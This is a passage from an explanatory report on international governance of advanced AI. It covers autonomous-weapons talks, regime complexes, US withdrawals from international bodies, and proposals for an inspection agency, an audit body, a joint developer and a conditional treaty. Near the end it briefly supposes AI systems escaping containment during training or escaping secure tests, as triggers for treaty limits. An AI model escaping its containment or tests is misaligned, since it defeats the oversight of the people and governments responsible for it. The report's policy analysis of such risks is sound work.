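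The CCW's members then met in Geneva in the week of 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly (Mother Jones, *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations*, 2026), but the United States, Israel and Russia were opposed. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. The members settled on two more years of work, until 2028, in which experts will develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", since governments had never before agreed to draft anything.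 The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding law.

Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that the more able governments were to use autonomous weapons, the less willing they have generally been to accept even non-binding limits on them. The CCW's consensus rule gives those most able to use the weapons a veto. Supporters of a ban could negotiate outside the CCW, as they did with landmines. When the CCW's members failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate separately, and they finished a treaty within about a year. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN committee resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, so a similar effort would not lack members.

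The main military powers probably wouldn't join it, though. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. Many non-members stopped exporting mines anyway, but Russia has laid them across Ukraine since 2022. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the treaty, citing the Russian threat. A ban without these powers may therefore last only until a member feels threatened by one of them.

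Meanwhile, armies are settling some of the questions through what they do in war. Many drones in the war in Ukraine use AI to steer themselves over the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones. Such a drone may fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon if a person has already picked the target, but letting the software pick targets too would be a small step. Chesterman adds that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its cause.

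### The states outside the AI initiatives

In 2024 the UN's advisers on AI checked which countries took part in the seven most important international AI initiatives. Chesterman, who was their principal researcher, reports that only the seven G7 members belonged to all of them, and at least a hundred states belonged to none.

Participation has widened since then. The New Delhi declaration attracted 86 countries, and the UN's Global Dialogue is open to all. But a country that joins late usually has to accept an agenda that others have written. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg, host of the podcast *Global Dispatches*, that when negotiators raised AI safety in the talks on the Global Digital Compact, some developing countries asked whether it was a way to deny them access to the technology, and suspected another arrangement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Dwan thinks agreement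 on the need to manage the risks has since grown.

These absences may matter little for a limit on the largest training runs, because few of the absent countries train advanced models and a handful of governments could enforce the limit. They are likely to matter more for misuse, because criminals can work from almost anywhere. Developers could also move to whichever country regulates them least, and a government that had no part in writing the rules has less reason to turn them away.

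### Overlapping bodies

Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" in a 2004 article on crop genes, to describe a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no agreed ranking among them. In 1983 members of the UN's food agency declared plant genes a common heritage that everyone should be able to use. The 1992 biodiversity convention then recognised each state's sovereignty over the genetic resources on its territory. From 1995 the World Trade Organization required its members to give legal protection to new plant varieties. A company that bred a new wheat from a wild grass could thus find support for three different answers about who owned the genes.

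Conflicts between such rules can reach a tribunal, but it usually applies the rules of the body it belongs to. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO about European delays in approving genetically modified crops. The EU pointed to a newer environmental treaty, the Cartagena Protocol, which allows importing countries to be cautious when the science is uncertain. In 2006 the WTO panel decided that it did not have to take the protocol into account, because some WTO members, including the three complaining countries, had not joined it.

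When regimes overlap, states can take a question to whichever body suits them, which scholars call forum-shopping. In the 1980s the United States was unhappy with the UN's agency for intellectual property, where developing countries had a majority and the rules lacked penalties. It moved the subject into trade negotiations, where it could offer access to its market in return for stronger patent protection. States may also adopt a rule in one body that deliberately contradicts a rule in another, to force a renegotiation there.

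Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, saw advantages in the arrangement. They expected a single comprehensive regime only where the most powerful states want much the same thing across a whole subject. On climate, those states want different things, for three reasons. Climate change is a bundle of problems, such as cutting emissions, paying for new technology, compensating reluctant countries and sharing information, and each needs a different kind of agreement. Countries with similar interests prefer to keep the benefits of their own arrangements. And because countries became serious about climate at different times, those that acted early built institutions that they now have little wish to rebuild.

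Keohane and Victor compared the spread of climate institutions to the Cambrian explosion, when many new animal forms appeared and only some survived. States try out several institutions and can drop those that fail. Some of the most useful climate measures came from bodies set up for other purposes. The ozone treaty had probably done more to limit warming gases than the Kyoto Protocol had. The G20, a forum for large economies, agreed in 2009 to reduce fossil fuel subsidies.

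After the United States rejected Kyoto, President George W. Bush's government set up a clean technology partnership with five other Asia-Pacific countries. Of the six, only Japan was bound by a Kyoto target. Keohane and Victor thought the partnership never lived up to its potential, partly because some of Bush's officials were hostile to any climate effort. At least at the start, it is hard to tell whether a club like this is a serious effort or a way to avoid commitments.

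Keohane and Victor therefore argued that the parts of a regime complex should be coherent, effective, clear in what they require, durable, accountable and well informed. Harvard's Belfer Center, summarising their work, noted that the climate arrangements of the time did not meet these standards. In his lecture slides *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane (2010) conceded that the best comprehensive regime would be better than a regime complex, and called for making "the best of a bad situation". The case for a regime complex thus rests on comparing it with the comprehensive treaty that governments would actually sign, which on climate was a weak one.

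Advanced AI already has a regime complex. The UN, the OECD, the G7, the Council of Europe, the EU and the AI summits have all produced principles, and two scientific reports cover much the same evidence. Two panels that check each other's findings are probably worth the extra cost. But the overlap is greatest on general principles and shrinks where rules would make somebody lose money or an advantage. None of these bodies could have required OpenAI to tell Australia about its breach within three days.

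### Companies and the treaties between states

International law mostly applies to governments, which are supposed to control the companies in their territory. Chesterman illustrates this with the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, in which UN members committed to making their digital laws comply with international law, including human rights law, but only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights.

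Chesterman argues more broadly that private firms now decide which frontier AI systems to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release them. They also hold much of the expertise that regulators would need. The chemical industry had similar advantages over governments in the 1980s, but no chemical company was writing the rules for its product's use in war. In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense clashed publicly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the department not to use the company's Claude model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. With no treaty on autonomous weapons, a supplier was trying to set a limit that governments had failed to agree on. Even if the limit is welcome, a supplier can change its terms, and the customer can switch suppliers.

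States can still control these companies. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips, and a January 2025 rule from the Biden administration extended its controls to the weights of some models. The next administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but kept controls on chips. Chesterman takes this as evidence that state power over AI depends on who is in office. The governments with jurisdiction over the leading developers could require much more of them than they do, so part of the gap in how the regimes cover companies is a choice.

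### Gridlock

In *Gridlock* (2013), Thomas Hale, David Held and Kevin Young argued that governments had become so bad at filling gaps like these because the institutions of 1945 had succeeded. Peace among the great powers and open trade allowed many more countries to grow rich and tied their economies more closely together. Governments then faced deeper shared problems and needed the consent of more countries to solve them.

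They described four obstacles:

- **More powers at the table.** Twenty-three countries concluded the first global trade agreement in 1947. More than 150 belonged to the WTO when its main round of negotiations broke down in 2008.
- **Inertia.** Old institutions preserve the balance of power of their founding. The five permanent members of the Security Council have held their seats since 1945, and each of them can block a change to the UN Charter.
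- **Harder problems.** Negotiators have moved from tariffs and telegrams to matters such as energy and farming, which affect voters' daily lives.
- **Fragmentation.** With many bodies on one subject, governments spend more effort on coordination and can more easily avoid a decision.

The account fits the trade talks well but autonomous weapons less well, because the United States and the Soviet Union already dominated arms control when governments adopted the CCW in 1980, and the consensus rule would have given each a veto then too. The main obstacle to limiting these weapons seems to be an older one, that countries with strong armies see little reason to restrain them.

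Others think the diagnosis is too gloomy. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The System Worked* (2014) that economic cooperation succeeded after the 2008 financial crisis, because governments largely kept their markets open and trade recovered much faster than in the 1930s. In *Beyond Gridlock* (2017), Hale and Held themselves, with several colleagues, examined cases where governments, experts or campaigners had made progress despite gridlock. More recent examples include a WTO agreement against harmful fishing subsidies, which took effect in September 2025, and a treaty on protecting marine life in the high seas, which took effect in January 2026.

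These successes suggest that partial cooperation can continue while the larger negotiations stall, but they do not show that it is enough. The fishing agreement covers the most harmful subsidies and left for later talks much of the harder question of how to limit payments that let fleets grow too large.

Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis, as when two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly argues that rapid progress on governing AI may become politically possible only in a crisis. But crises are neither always necessary nor always sufficient. Governments formed the telegraph union without a disaster, and they left the central bargain of their pandemic treaty unfinished after Covid-19. The AI breaches of summer 2026 led to a burst of declarations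 but no binding international duty.

### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered his government to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them connected with the UN. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) said the bodies no longer served American interests. The list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes the UN climate convention, the IPCC, the UN's register of arms transfers, an Asian network for sharing information on piracy, and study groups on cotton and on lead and zinc. For UN bodies, withdrawal meant ending participation and funding as far as the law permits, because some are departments of the UN's own staff and have no membership to resign. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism*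 (2026) found the practical effect hard to measure, because the government had already been pulling back.

The United States will leave the climate convention on 27 February 2027, the first state to do so (OKDiario, *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027*). It has already stopped paying and did not submit its emissions data in 2025. It left the World Health Organization in January 2026 and is due to leave UNESCO, the UN education and culture agency, at the end of December. In September it left a Council of Europe anti-corruption group that only Russia and Belarus had left before (Lee 2026, *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*). In November it stayed away from the UN's review of its human rights record for the second year running. No other country has ever missed two reviews (Texas Public Radio 2026, *U.S. boycotts U.N. human rights review for second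 year running*).

Arms control has weakened through expiry and deadlock as well as withdrawal. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Its end in February 2026 left the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in decades.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members held their regular review in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and failed to agree on a final text for the third time in a row. Associated Press' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported that the chairman did not say which countries had blocked it, but the United States and Iran had quarrelled throughout. The chairman had already cut the text considerably. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) described a late version that no longer directly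 called for talks on a successor to New START or mentioned removing nuclear weapons from the Korean peninsula.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, noted that each of the three failures resulted from a single regional dispute, and argued that these conferences should not focus on such disputes. In 2022, for example, Russia blocked the text over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. The failures have somewhat weakened the treaty's standing, but its members remain bound by it whatever happens at the reviews, and inspectors kept working in most member states.

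### Why states leave, and where they stay

States have long withdrawn from treaties, and not always out of hostility. In a 2005 article, *Exiting Treaties*, the law professor Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties since 1945, some by states replacing an old agreement with a newer one. Helfer also pointed out that a right to leave can make governments willing to join, or to accept stricter terms, because they can get out if the bargain goes wrong.

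A state can threaten to leave a regime to win better terms. In October 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, because the union's rates let Chinese sellers post small parcels to America more cheaply than American sellers could. A year later the other members let it set its own rates, and it stayed. Domestic politics can also lead a state to leave. The United States left UNESCO in 1984, rejoined in 2003, left again in 2018 and rejoined in 2023. Partners of such a country have to plan for its next government as well as its current one.

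Whether a country leaves also depends on what it would lose. Anyone can read the IPCC's reports for free, and a state outside the climate convention still benefits from other countries' emission cuts. The American list of 66 withdrawals did not include the IAEA, ICAO, the International Telecommunication Union or the International Maritime Organization. If it left them, the United States would have less say over the radio frequencies its satellites use and the rules its aircraft must meet abroad, and it would lose its seat on the IAEA board that deals with Iran's uranium. These bodies and the ozone treaty mostly kept working through 2026. However, Iran shut out most inspections, and American threats helped postpone the shipping charge in 2025.

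States sometimes leave regimes that are useful to them. The United States left the WHO, whose outbreak warnings are valuable to any country. It will still get some of that information from the press and other governments, so the loss is slow and hard for voters to see. The same may be true of leaving an AI body that mainly published research and incident reports.

### When one gap is enough

Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that patchy governance might be fatal. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asked what would have happened if physicists had found that anyone could make an atomic bomb from a piece of metal, some glass and an electric current.

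Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve its collective action problems, and human motives vary so widely that some people would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom did not claim to have proved the hypothesis, but he thought nobody could be confident that it was false.

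Bostrom distinguished several kinds of danger. In one, bombs are so easy to make that a few destructive individuals are enough to cause disaster. In another, powerful states have a strong incentive to strike first. In a third, a great many people each do slight harm, as in a much worse version of global warming. Keohane and Victor found a real problem like the first in proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. A few states could do this alone, so the difficulty is stopping them from acting, whereas with emissions it is getting them to make cuts.

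To see what the argument depends on, suppose that each person who can cause a catastrophe, and whom nobody controls, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others.

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Share under effective control | Chance of catastrophe within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 99 per cent |
| 1,000 | 90 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 1,000 | 99 per cent | 5 per cent |
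| 1 million | 99 per cent | Almost certain |
| 1 million | 99.99 per cent | 39 per cent |

If a thousand people have a catastrophic capability, partial control greatly reduces the danger, but if a million have it, even controlling 99 per cent of them is nearly useless. Regimes that cover only some countries and firms could therefore do a lot of good if a catastrophic AI capability stays inside a few large data centres, but very little if it spreads in models that anyone can download and run.

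Bostrom thought that a world where nuclear bombs were easy to make could be stable only with extremely effective policing, and that it would also need effective global governance to deal with dangers from states. To show what such policing might involve, he imagined everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that software and officials would monitor. He did not recommend building this system at once, and he acknowledged that it could help a despot.

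The main objection to his remedy is that a government able to watch everyone to prevent mass murder could also watch its opponents. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in a 2008 essay that totalitarian states have tended to weaken when their leaders died or when their people compared life with that in freer countries, and that a single world government would remove the comparison. People who take both dangers seriously have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe that may never become possible against the risk of permanent tyranny, and no one has good estimates of either.

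The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gave a different reason to doubt that solutions must come from a single authority. She studied communities that had managed shared resources for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to graze more cows on the common alp than they could feed through the winter. Villagers could count the cows, and they fined those who sent too many. Ostrom found that such arrangements lasted when the users had a say in the rules, monitored one another and started with mild penalties.

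In 2010 Ostrom extended the argument to climate change. She wanted a "polycentric" system, in which cities, regions, countries and international bodies each act on their own authority and learn from one another. Her earlier studies of American police had found that small departments often did better than large ones at patrols, while large ones ran crime laboratories more efficiently, so the right scale depended on the task. She thought that waiting for a global climate treaty would waste time and lose the benefit of experiments, though she did not think local efforts could replace one.

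Ostrom's evidence comes from resources that wear out gradually, where one cheat does limited harm and the others have time to respond, so it applies much better to Bostrom's danger of many small harms than to his easy bombs. Having many authorities can still help with sudden dangers if each can refuse approval. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing needed several regulators to approve the aircraft before it could sell it worldwide, so one regulator's mistake was less likely to determine the outcome. By contrast, a developer planning a dangerous training run needs only one government willing to host it. Stricter rules elsewhere will not stop the run unless the governments there control something essential to it, such as chips.

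## Proposals for an international institution for advanced AI

In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed an agency like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and UN Secretary-General Guterres soon supported the idea. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the search for a single body had faded within a year, because the problems were too varied and the great powers too divided. The idea returned in September 2026, when Finland and Norway led a call for UN members to explore a new institution. Supporters can choose from several designs, but many people see no need for a new body.

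### The case against a new body

Companies understand their own systems better than diplomats do, and governments already have regulators and courts. American policy largely follows this reasoning. An executive order of June 2026 paired innovation with security but rejected "overly burdensome regulation", according to Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026). Some sceptics also suspect that the leading companies want rules that would entrench their dominance.

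The best-known precedent for experts governing themselves comes from biology. In 1975, after a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules for resuming the work. Laws in just two countries could also cover most frontier training, because the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the capacity of the largest known AI clusters.

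Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager argue in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024) that a profession can restrain its members only if they agree on the aim and would not gain more by ignoring it. The Asilomar rules did not prevent a scientist from creating gene-edited babies decades later. When AI researchers met there in 2017, they agreed on principles but no concrete limits. National law is stronger, but a government that fears falling behind may weaken its own rules or exempt its military. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called self-regulation by AI companies "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

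National law can probably handle most harm that stays in one country and that a court can trace to a company. It does less for countries without a capable regulator. And if the United States and China each passed a good law, neither would know whether the other was enforcing it.

### Nuclear energy, aviation and AI compared

Most proposals borrow from the regimes for nuclear energy or aviation. The table compares the three technologies.

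| | Nuclear energy | Civil aviation | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Large aircraft, nearly all from two companies, and airports | Advanced chips, with one to three suppliers at many steps |
| Who develops it | States at first, now also licensed companies | Companies under national regulators | Mostly a few American and Chinese companies |
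| Ease of copying | Hard, because each bomb needs its own material | Hard, because each aircraft needs a factory | Easy once a developer has trained the model |
| Agreement on the danger | Wide since 1945 | Wide, since crashes are public | Wide on hacking and fraud, poor on loss of control |
| Value of civilian use | About a tenth of the world's electricity | About 5 billion passengers a year | Possible uses in nearly every industry |
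| Substitutes | Other fuels for electricity, but nothing equal to the bomb as a deterrent | Few for long journeys | Weaker models for many tasks, but nothing known that replaces a lead in the strongest |

Some of these differences change only how a lesson applies to AI. IAEA inspectors deal with governments, whereas AI inspectors would mostly deal with companies, probably through national regulators. This might help, because companies cannot ignore laws as easily as states can ignore treaties. Inspectors could also still focus on a bottleneck, in this case chips, although they would have to check what the chips are doing as well as count them.

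Copying does more damage to the nuclear comparison, which applies to the training of a model and largely fails once the file is loose.

Aviation is a limited model for governing AI because governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. No airline gains from a crash, so governments accept common safety rules fairly easily. They would probably accept common reporting of AI accidents for the same reason, but a government that doubts the danger will see a limit on capability as a pure loss. Civilian demand also makes it harder to restrict the technology to a few holders. Governments could confine uranium enrichment to a few plants because few businesses needed their own, but a great many businesses want powerful AI.

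### An inspection agency

Belfield gives one of the more detailed plans for an International AI Agency. Like the IAEA, it would spread the benefits of the technology and check for misuse. National regulators would handle most of the oversight. Before a very large training run, a developer would notify its regulator, submit a case that the run was safe, and show that the model would be hard to steal. Data centres would report how customers used them, and outside experts would test the model before release. The agency would harmonise national rules and monitor whether regulators applied them. It could grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes, starting with joint tests and moving on to trial inspections.

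Its best argument is the scale of frontier training. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, and a run 10,000 times larger would be possible by 2030. That run would use tens of millions of chips like Nvidia's H100 and as much electricity as a city of a million people. Even with 20 million H100s at full speed, it would take about four months. A state would struggle to hide such a project, and only five to ten companies could attempt it.

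The great powers have never accepted inspections of themselves as intrusive as the IAEA's full inspections. Emery‑Xu and colleagues add that software weapons are harder to inspect than explosives, because a rival that learns how a cyber weapon works can defend against it, while counting shells does not make them less useful.

Defenders of an agency can answer that it would inspect companies. A government might even welcome this, because an outside inspector's findings would reassure a rival more than the government's own assurances would. Simple rules, such as a ban on every training run above a certain size, would also help because an inspector could enforce them without judging what each run is for. This answer works as long as companies do the frontier work. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think it would be dangerous to count on that, because governments are likely to take a larger part as AI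 becomes more powerful. Belfield concedes that the plan would also be much less useful if developers learned to train leading models with much less computing power or on scattered machines.

### A standards and audit body

An AI body modelled on ICAO would set common standards for testing, security and accident reporting. National regulators would apply them, and the body would audit the regulators. Its investigators would study accidents to prevent future ones and leave the courts to assign blame.

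This model suits a technology that is already in everyday use. Companies that sell in many countries would prefer one set of rules, and the growing AI auditing industry has no agreed standard. Governments could also leave chip exports and other commercial disputes to separate talks, as they did with airline routes in 1944. The body would not need the right to enter data centres against a government's wishes.

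It would be hard to decide what the standards should contain. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes AI model testing as an immature science. Small changes in the wording of a question can noticeably change a model's score, and testers cannot foresee every way a model might cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A certificate for an AI model would lack the century of accident investigations behind an aircraft certificate, so it could give people more confidence than the evidence justifies.

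The body could begin with matters that auditors know how to check, such as whether outside testers had enough access, whether a company kept records of what its AI agents did, and how well it protects its model files. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of protection for these files, the third of which should stop most criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached that level. Auditors could check a company's level without settling any dispute about superintelligence.

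The Chicago Convention does not cover military aircraft, and an AI body modelled on it would probably not cover military AI. Emery‑Xu and colleagues therefore think civilian standards are useful but cannot stop a military race.

### A single international developer

Some researchers propose letting only one joint institution train models above a certain size. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil call theirs the Multinational AGI Consortium. Tolga Bilge proposes a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which would also do safety research.

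The idea goes back to March 1946, when a group of American advisers under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal reported on how to control atomic energy. They concluded unanimously that inspection offered "no prospect of security". Peaceful and military work look alike until a late stage, so inspectors would have to guess at intentions, and rivals would argue over every case.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every dangerous plant. Countries could use safer materials, for example in medicine. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its purpose, which would make inspection much simpler. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one state seized those on its soil, other countries would still have some.

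President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN, and Baruch changed it first. His version of 14 June 1946 added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that states ban and destroy the bombs before agreeing on controls. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

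The studies that Hatz reviewed give several reasons for the failure, including growing hostility between the two powers, fears of losing sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. One concluded that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The United States also saw little urgency, as Truman insisted that the Soviets would "never" build a bomb. Better terms might not have helped, since Stalin's programme was already under way.

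Emery‑Xu and colleagues think the 1946 plan's idea of exclusive international ownership deserves another look for AI. If only an international institution may own very large clusters of AI chips, inspectors need only look for other clusters and do not have to work out what each is doing. But cloud companies need such clusters to run ordinary AI services for their customers. If the rule allowed those, inspectors would again have to judge what each cluster was for, which the 1946 plan was meant to avoid.

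A joint developer would also be very powerful, and a government that took control of it could shut out the rest. Emery‑Xu and colleagues suggest two safeguards. Training could require digital keys held by several governments, so any of them could stop a run. Or the members could build the data centre where any major power could destroy it. The first depends on technology that researchers have only begun to explore, and the second would let any major power stop the project by force.

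A monopoly enforced through a limit on computing power also weakens as methods improve. Suppose only the joint laboratory may train models with more than 10²⁴ calculations, the limit that Miotti and Wasil propose, and the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year. After four years, an outsider could stay within the limit and match a model that once took 1.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. The members would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring more companies under the ban.

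Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and their companies, and would leave agreements with adversaries until last. Such a partnership would be easier to start than a global body, but to Beijing it would probably look much like the Baruch Plan, which Moscow refused in 1946.

### Have great powers ever given up a weapon they needed?

Emery‑Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology when they had no ready substitute for it. This finding bears on every proposed institution that would limit military AI.

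They test it on three apparent exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention banned weapons that could harm the attacker's own side, and nuclear weapons did the same job better. British analysts of the time thought biological weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of the hydrogen bomb. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, which few thought useful, and did not limit the development of nuclear weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences that would not have worked well anyway, and the United States withdrew once such defences looked more promising.

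Other agreements give the claim a harder test, and the table sets four of them beside two of the originals.

| Agreement | What major powers limited | What they could use instead | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Cruisers and submarines, in part | A race in cruisers; the treaty lapsed in 1936 after Japan gave notice |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | New weapons, tested underground |
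| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Secret Soviet violations |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences against missiles | More missiles of their own | American withdrawal in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles on ships and aircraft | Collapse in 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Conventional and nuclear weapons | Destruction of all declared stocks by 2023 |

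The Washington treaty comes closest to a counterexample. Most admirals in 1922 thought that battleships decided wars at sea and that cruisers could not replace them. Even so, the leading naval powers scrapped or cancelled dozens of large warships. But the treaty capped the size and number of a mature weapon that rivals could easily count, and did not stop anyone from developing new weapons.

Nuclear testing is another partial exception. From August 1996 to 2025, none of the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty announced a nuclear test explosion, although the treaty banning all such tests never took effect. Without test explosions, it was harder to develop new types of warhead, but all five already had proven designs and could study them with computer simulations.

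The claim holds up fairly well, but "ready substitute" is a loose term, and once a treaty has succeeded, someone can usually point to another weapon that did part of the job. The British assessment of biological weapons is better evidence because it predates the treaty. Few technologies have been this important, so the lack of a precedent shows that restraint is hard, but not that it is impossible.

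An international agreement on AI could have a more modest aim, like that of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were spreading radioactive fallout over their own citizens, and they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and underwater while they kept developing them. Rival governments might similarly agree on how developers contain and monitor AI systems during training, because a system that escaped could harm the country where it was being trained. There is much less precedent for a cap on what the systems can do.

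Emery‑Xu and colleagues see a stronger precedent in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few powers would keep the most advanced AI, agree on norms for using it, and give other countries access to its benefits without handing over the models. The members would not need to inspect one another intrusively, but the arrangement would divide the world into those with the technology and those without, as the nuclear treaty did. It also works best if the reward for taking risks falls over time. Nuclear reductions became possible once each superpower could retaliate after any attack, because an extra warhead was then worth little. If every advance in AI keeps bringing a military advantage, limiting the number of competitors will not stop those who remain from taking risks.

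### Several bodies sharing the work

The Carnegie Endowment expects a regime complex for AI, with different bodies to build scientific understanding, set standards, share benefits and protect collective security. Some bodies would admit every country and others only a few, and some would include companies. Governments could begin with non-binding rules where a treaty is not feasible.

Parts of what has been proposed already exist. The UN panel covers science, several safety institutes test models, the UN is seeking money for poorer countries, and the United States and China have agreed on a channel for incidents. Matthijs Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), which Chesterman reviewed, also rejects the search for a single blueprint. Maas would regulate AI systems by what they can do instead of banning particular techniques, which often have harmless uses too.

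Chesterman mainly objects that Maas often writes about what "we" should do, although the states and companies with real power may have little reason to do it. Chesterman thinks the most serious gap is the lack of agreed red lines, especially on AI that people could not control or contain. Several bodies can leave such a gap open for years, each assuming that another is responsible. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* describes something similar at a Security Council meeting on AI in September 2026, where many members said the Council should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies.

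Defenders of a looser system can point to human rights, where governments began with broad promises and added duties later. Chesterman accepts that non-binding rules can be a good start. But the two main treaties based on the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights took effect only in 1976. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years would find that pace far too slow.

An article in IPS Journal argues for starting with the task and building an institution around it, as governments did when they founded the International Energy Agency about a year after the 1973 oil shock. But the agency's founders were mostly rich oil importers that had suffered the same shock, and the leading AI powers do not yet have such a shared interest.

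### A treaty with a trigger

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty, whose strictest duties would depend on the size of a training run and the risk it posed. Developers that used more than a set amount of computing power would face audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee developers and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

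Governments could go further and sign a treaty now that would impose no limits until agreed danger signs appeared, which might include a model repeatedly escaping from secure tests. A government that thinks the danger is remote would give up little by signing. Agreement may also be easier before anybody knows who will win the race to build advanced AI, because a state that becomes confident of winning will probably want fewer limits. Emery‑Xu and colleagues compare the situation to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose fair rules because they do not know their own place in society.

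A trigger has to be something that states can measure, and the proposals set very different thresholds for the computation used in training. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would regulate training from 10²¹ calculations, which a single H100 could reach in about 12 days. PauseAI's threshold is 10²⁵, which would take 1,000 such chips nearly four months. Both are below Belfield's figure for GPT-4, a 2023 model. Computing power is only a rough guide to risk, so some researchers treat it as a first filter and would revise the threshold as often as every few months.

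Tests of dangerous abilities are more direct but harder to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Righetti, who points out that a model that cannot answer difficult biology questions is probably no help with a biological weapon, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti recommends designing tests that would persuade policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether AI lets non-experts do something they otherwise could not. Such a trial would be slow, and a new model might be released before the trial ended.

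The larger problem is political, because the state whose company produces a danger sign is probably ahead and has the most to lose from a pause. It may dispute the test result or discourage such tests. Treaty drafters could make the pause automatic unless members voted to lift it, as the 2015 Iran deal did with UN sanctions. They could also require developers to prove that a model is safe, as Miotti and Wasil propose, so that a company would gain nothing by avoiding tests. Neither rule would stop a powerful state from leaving the treaty. A negotiated limit also deters less than a real danger point, because a state that crosses it suffers only what the other members are willing to impose.

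### What governments, companies and the UN backed by December 2026

Finland and Norway lean towards the inspection agency. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said he would prefer an IAEA-like body within the UN but wanted to leave the form open, so that nobody would reject it merely for being part of the UN. It adds that Støre hoped the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency would take up the subject, since those groups are more focused.

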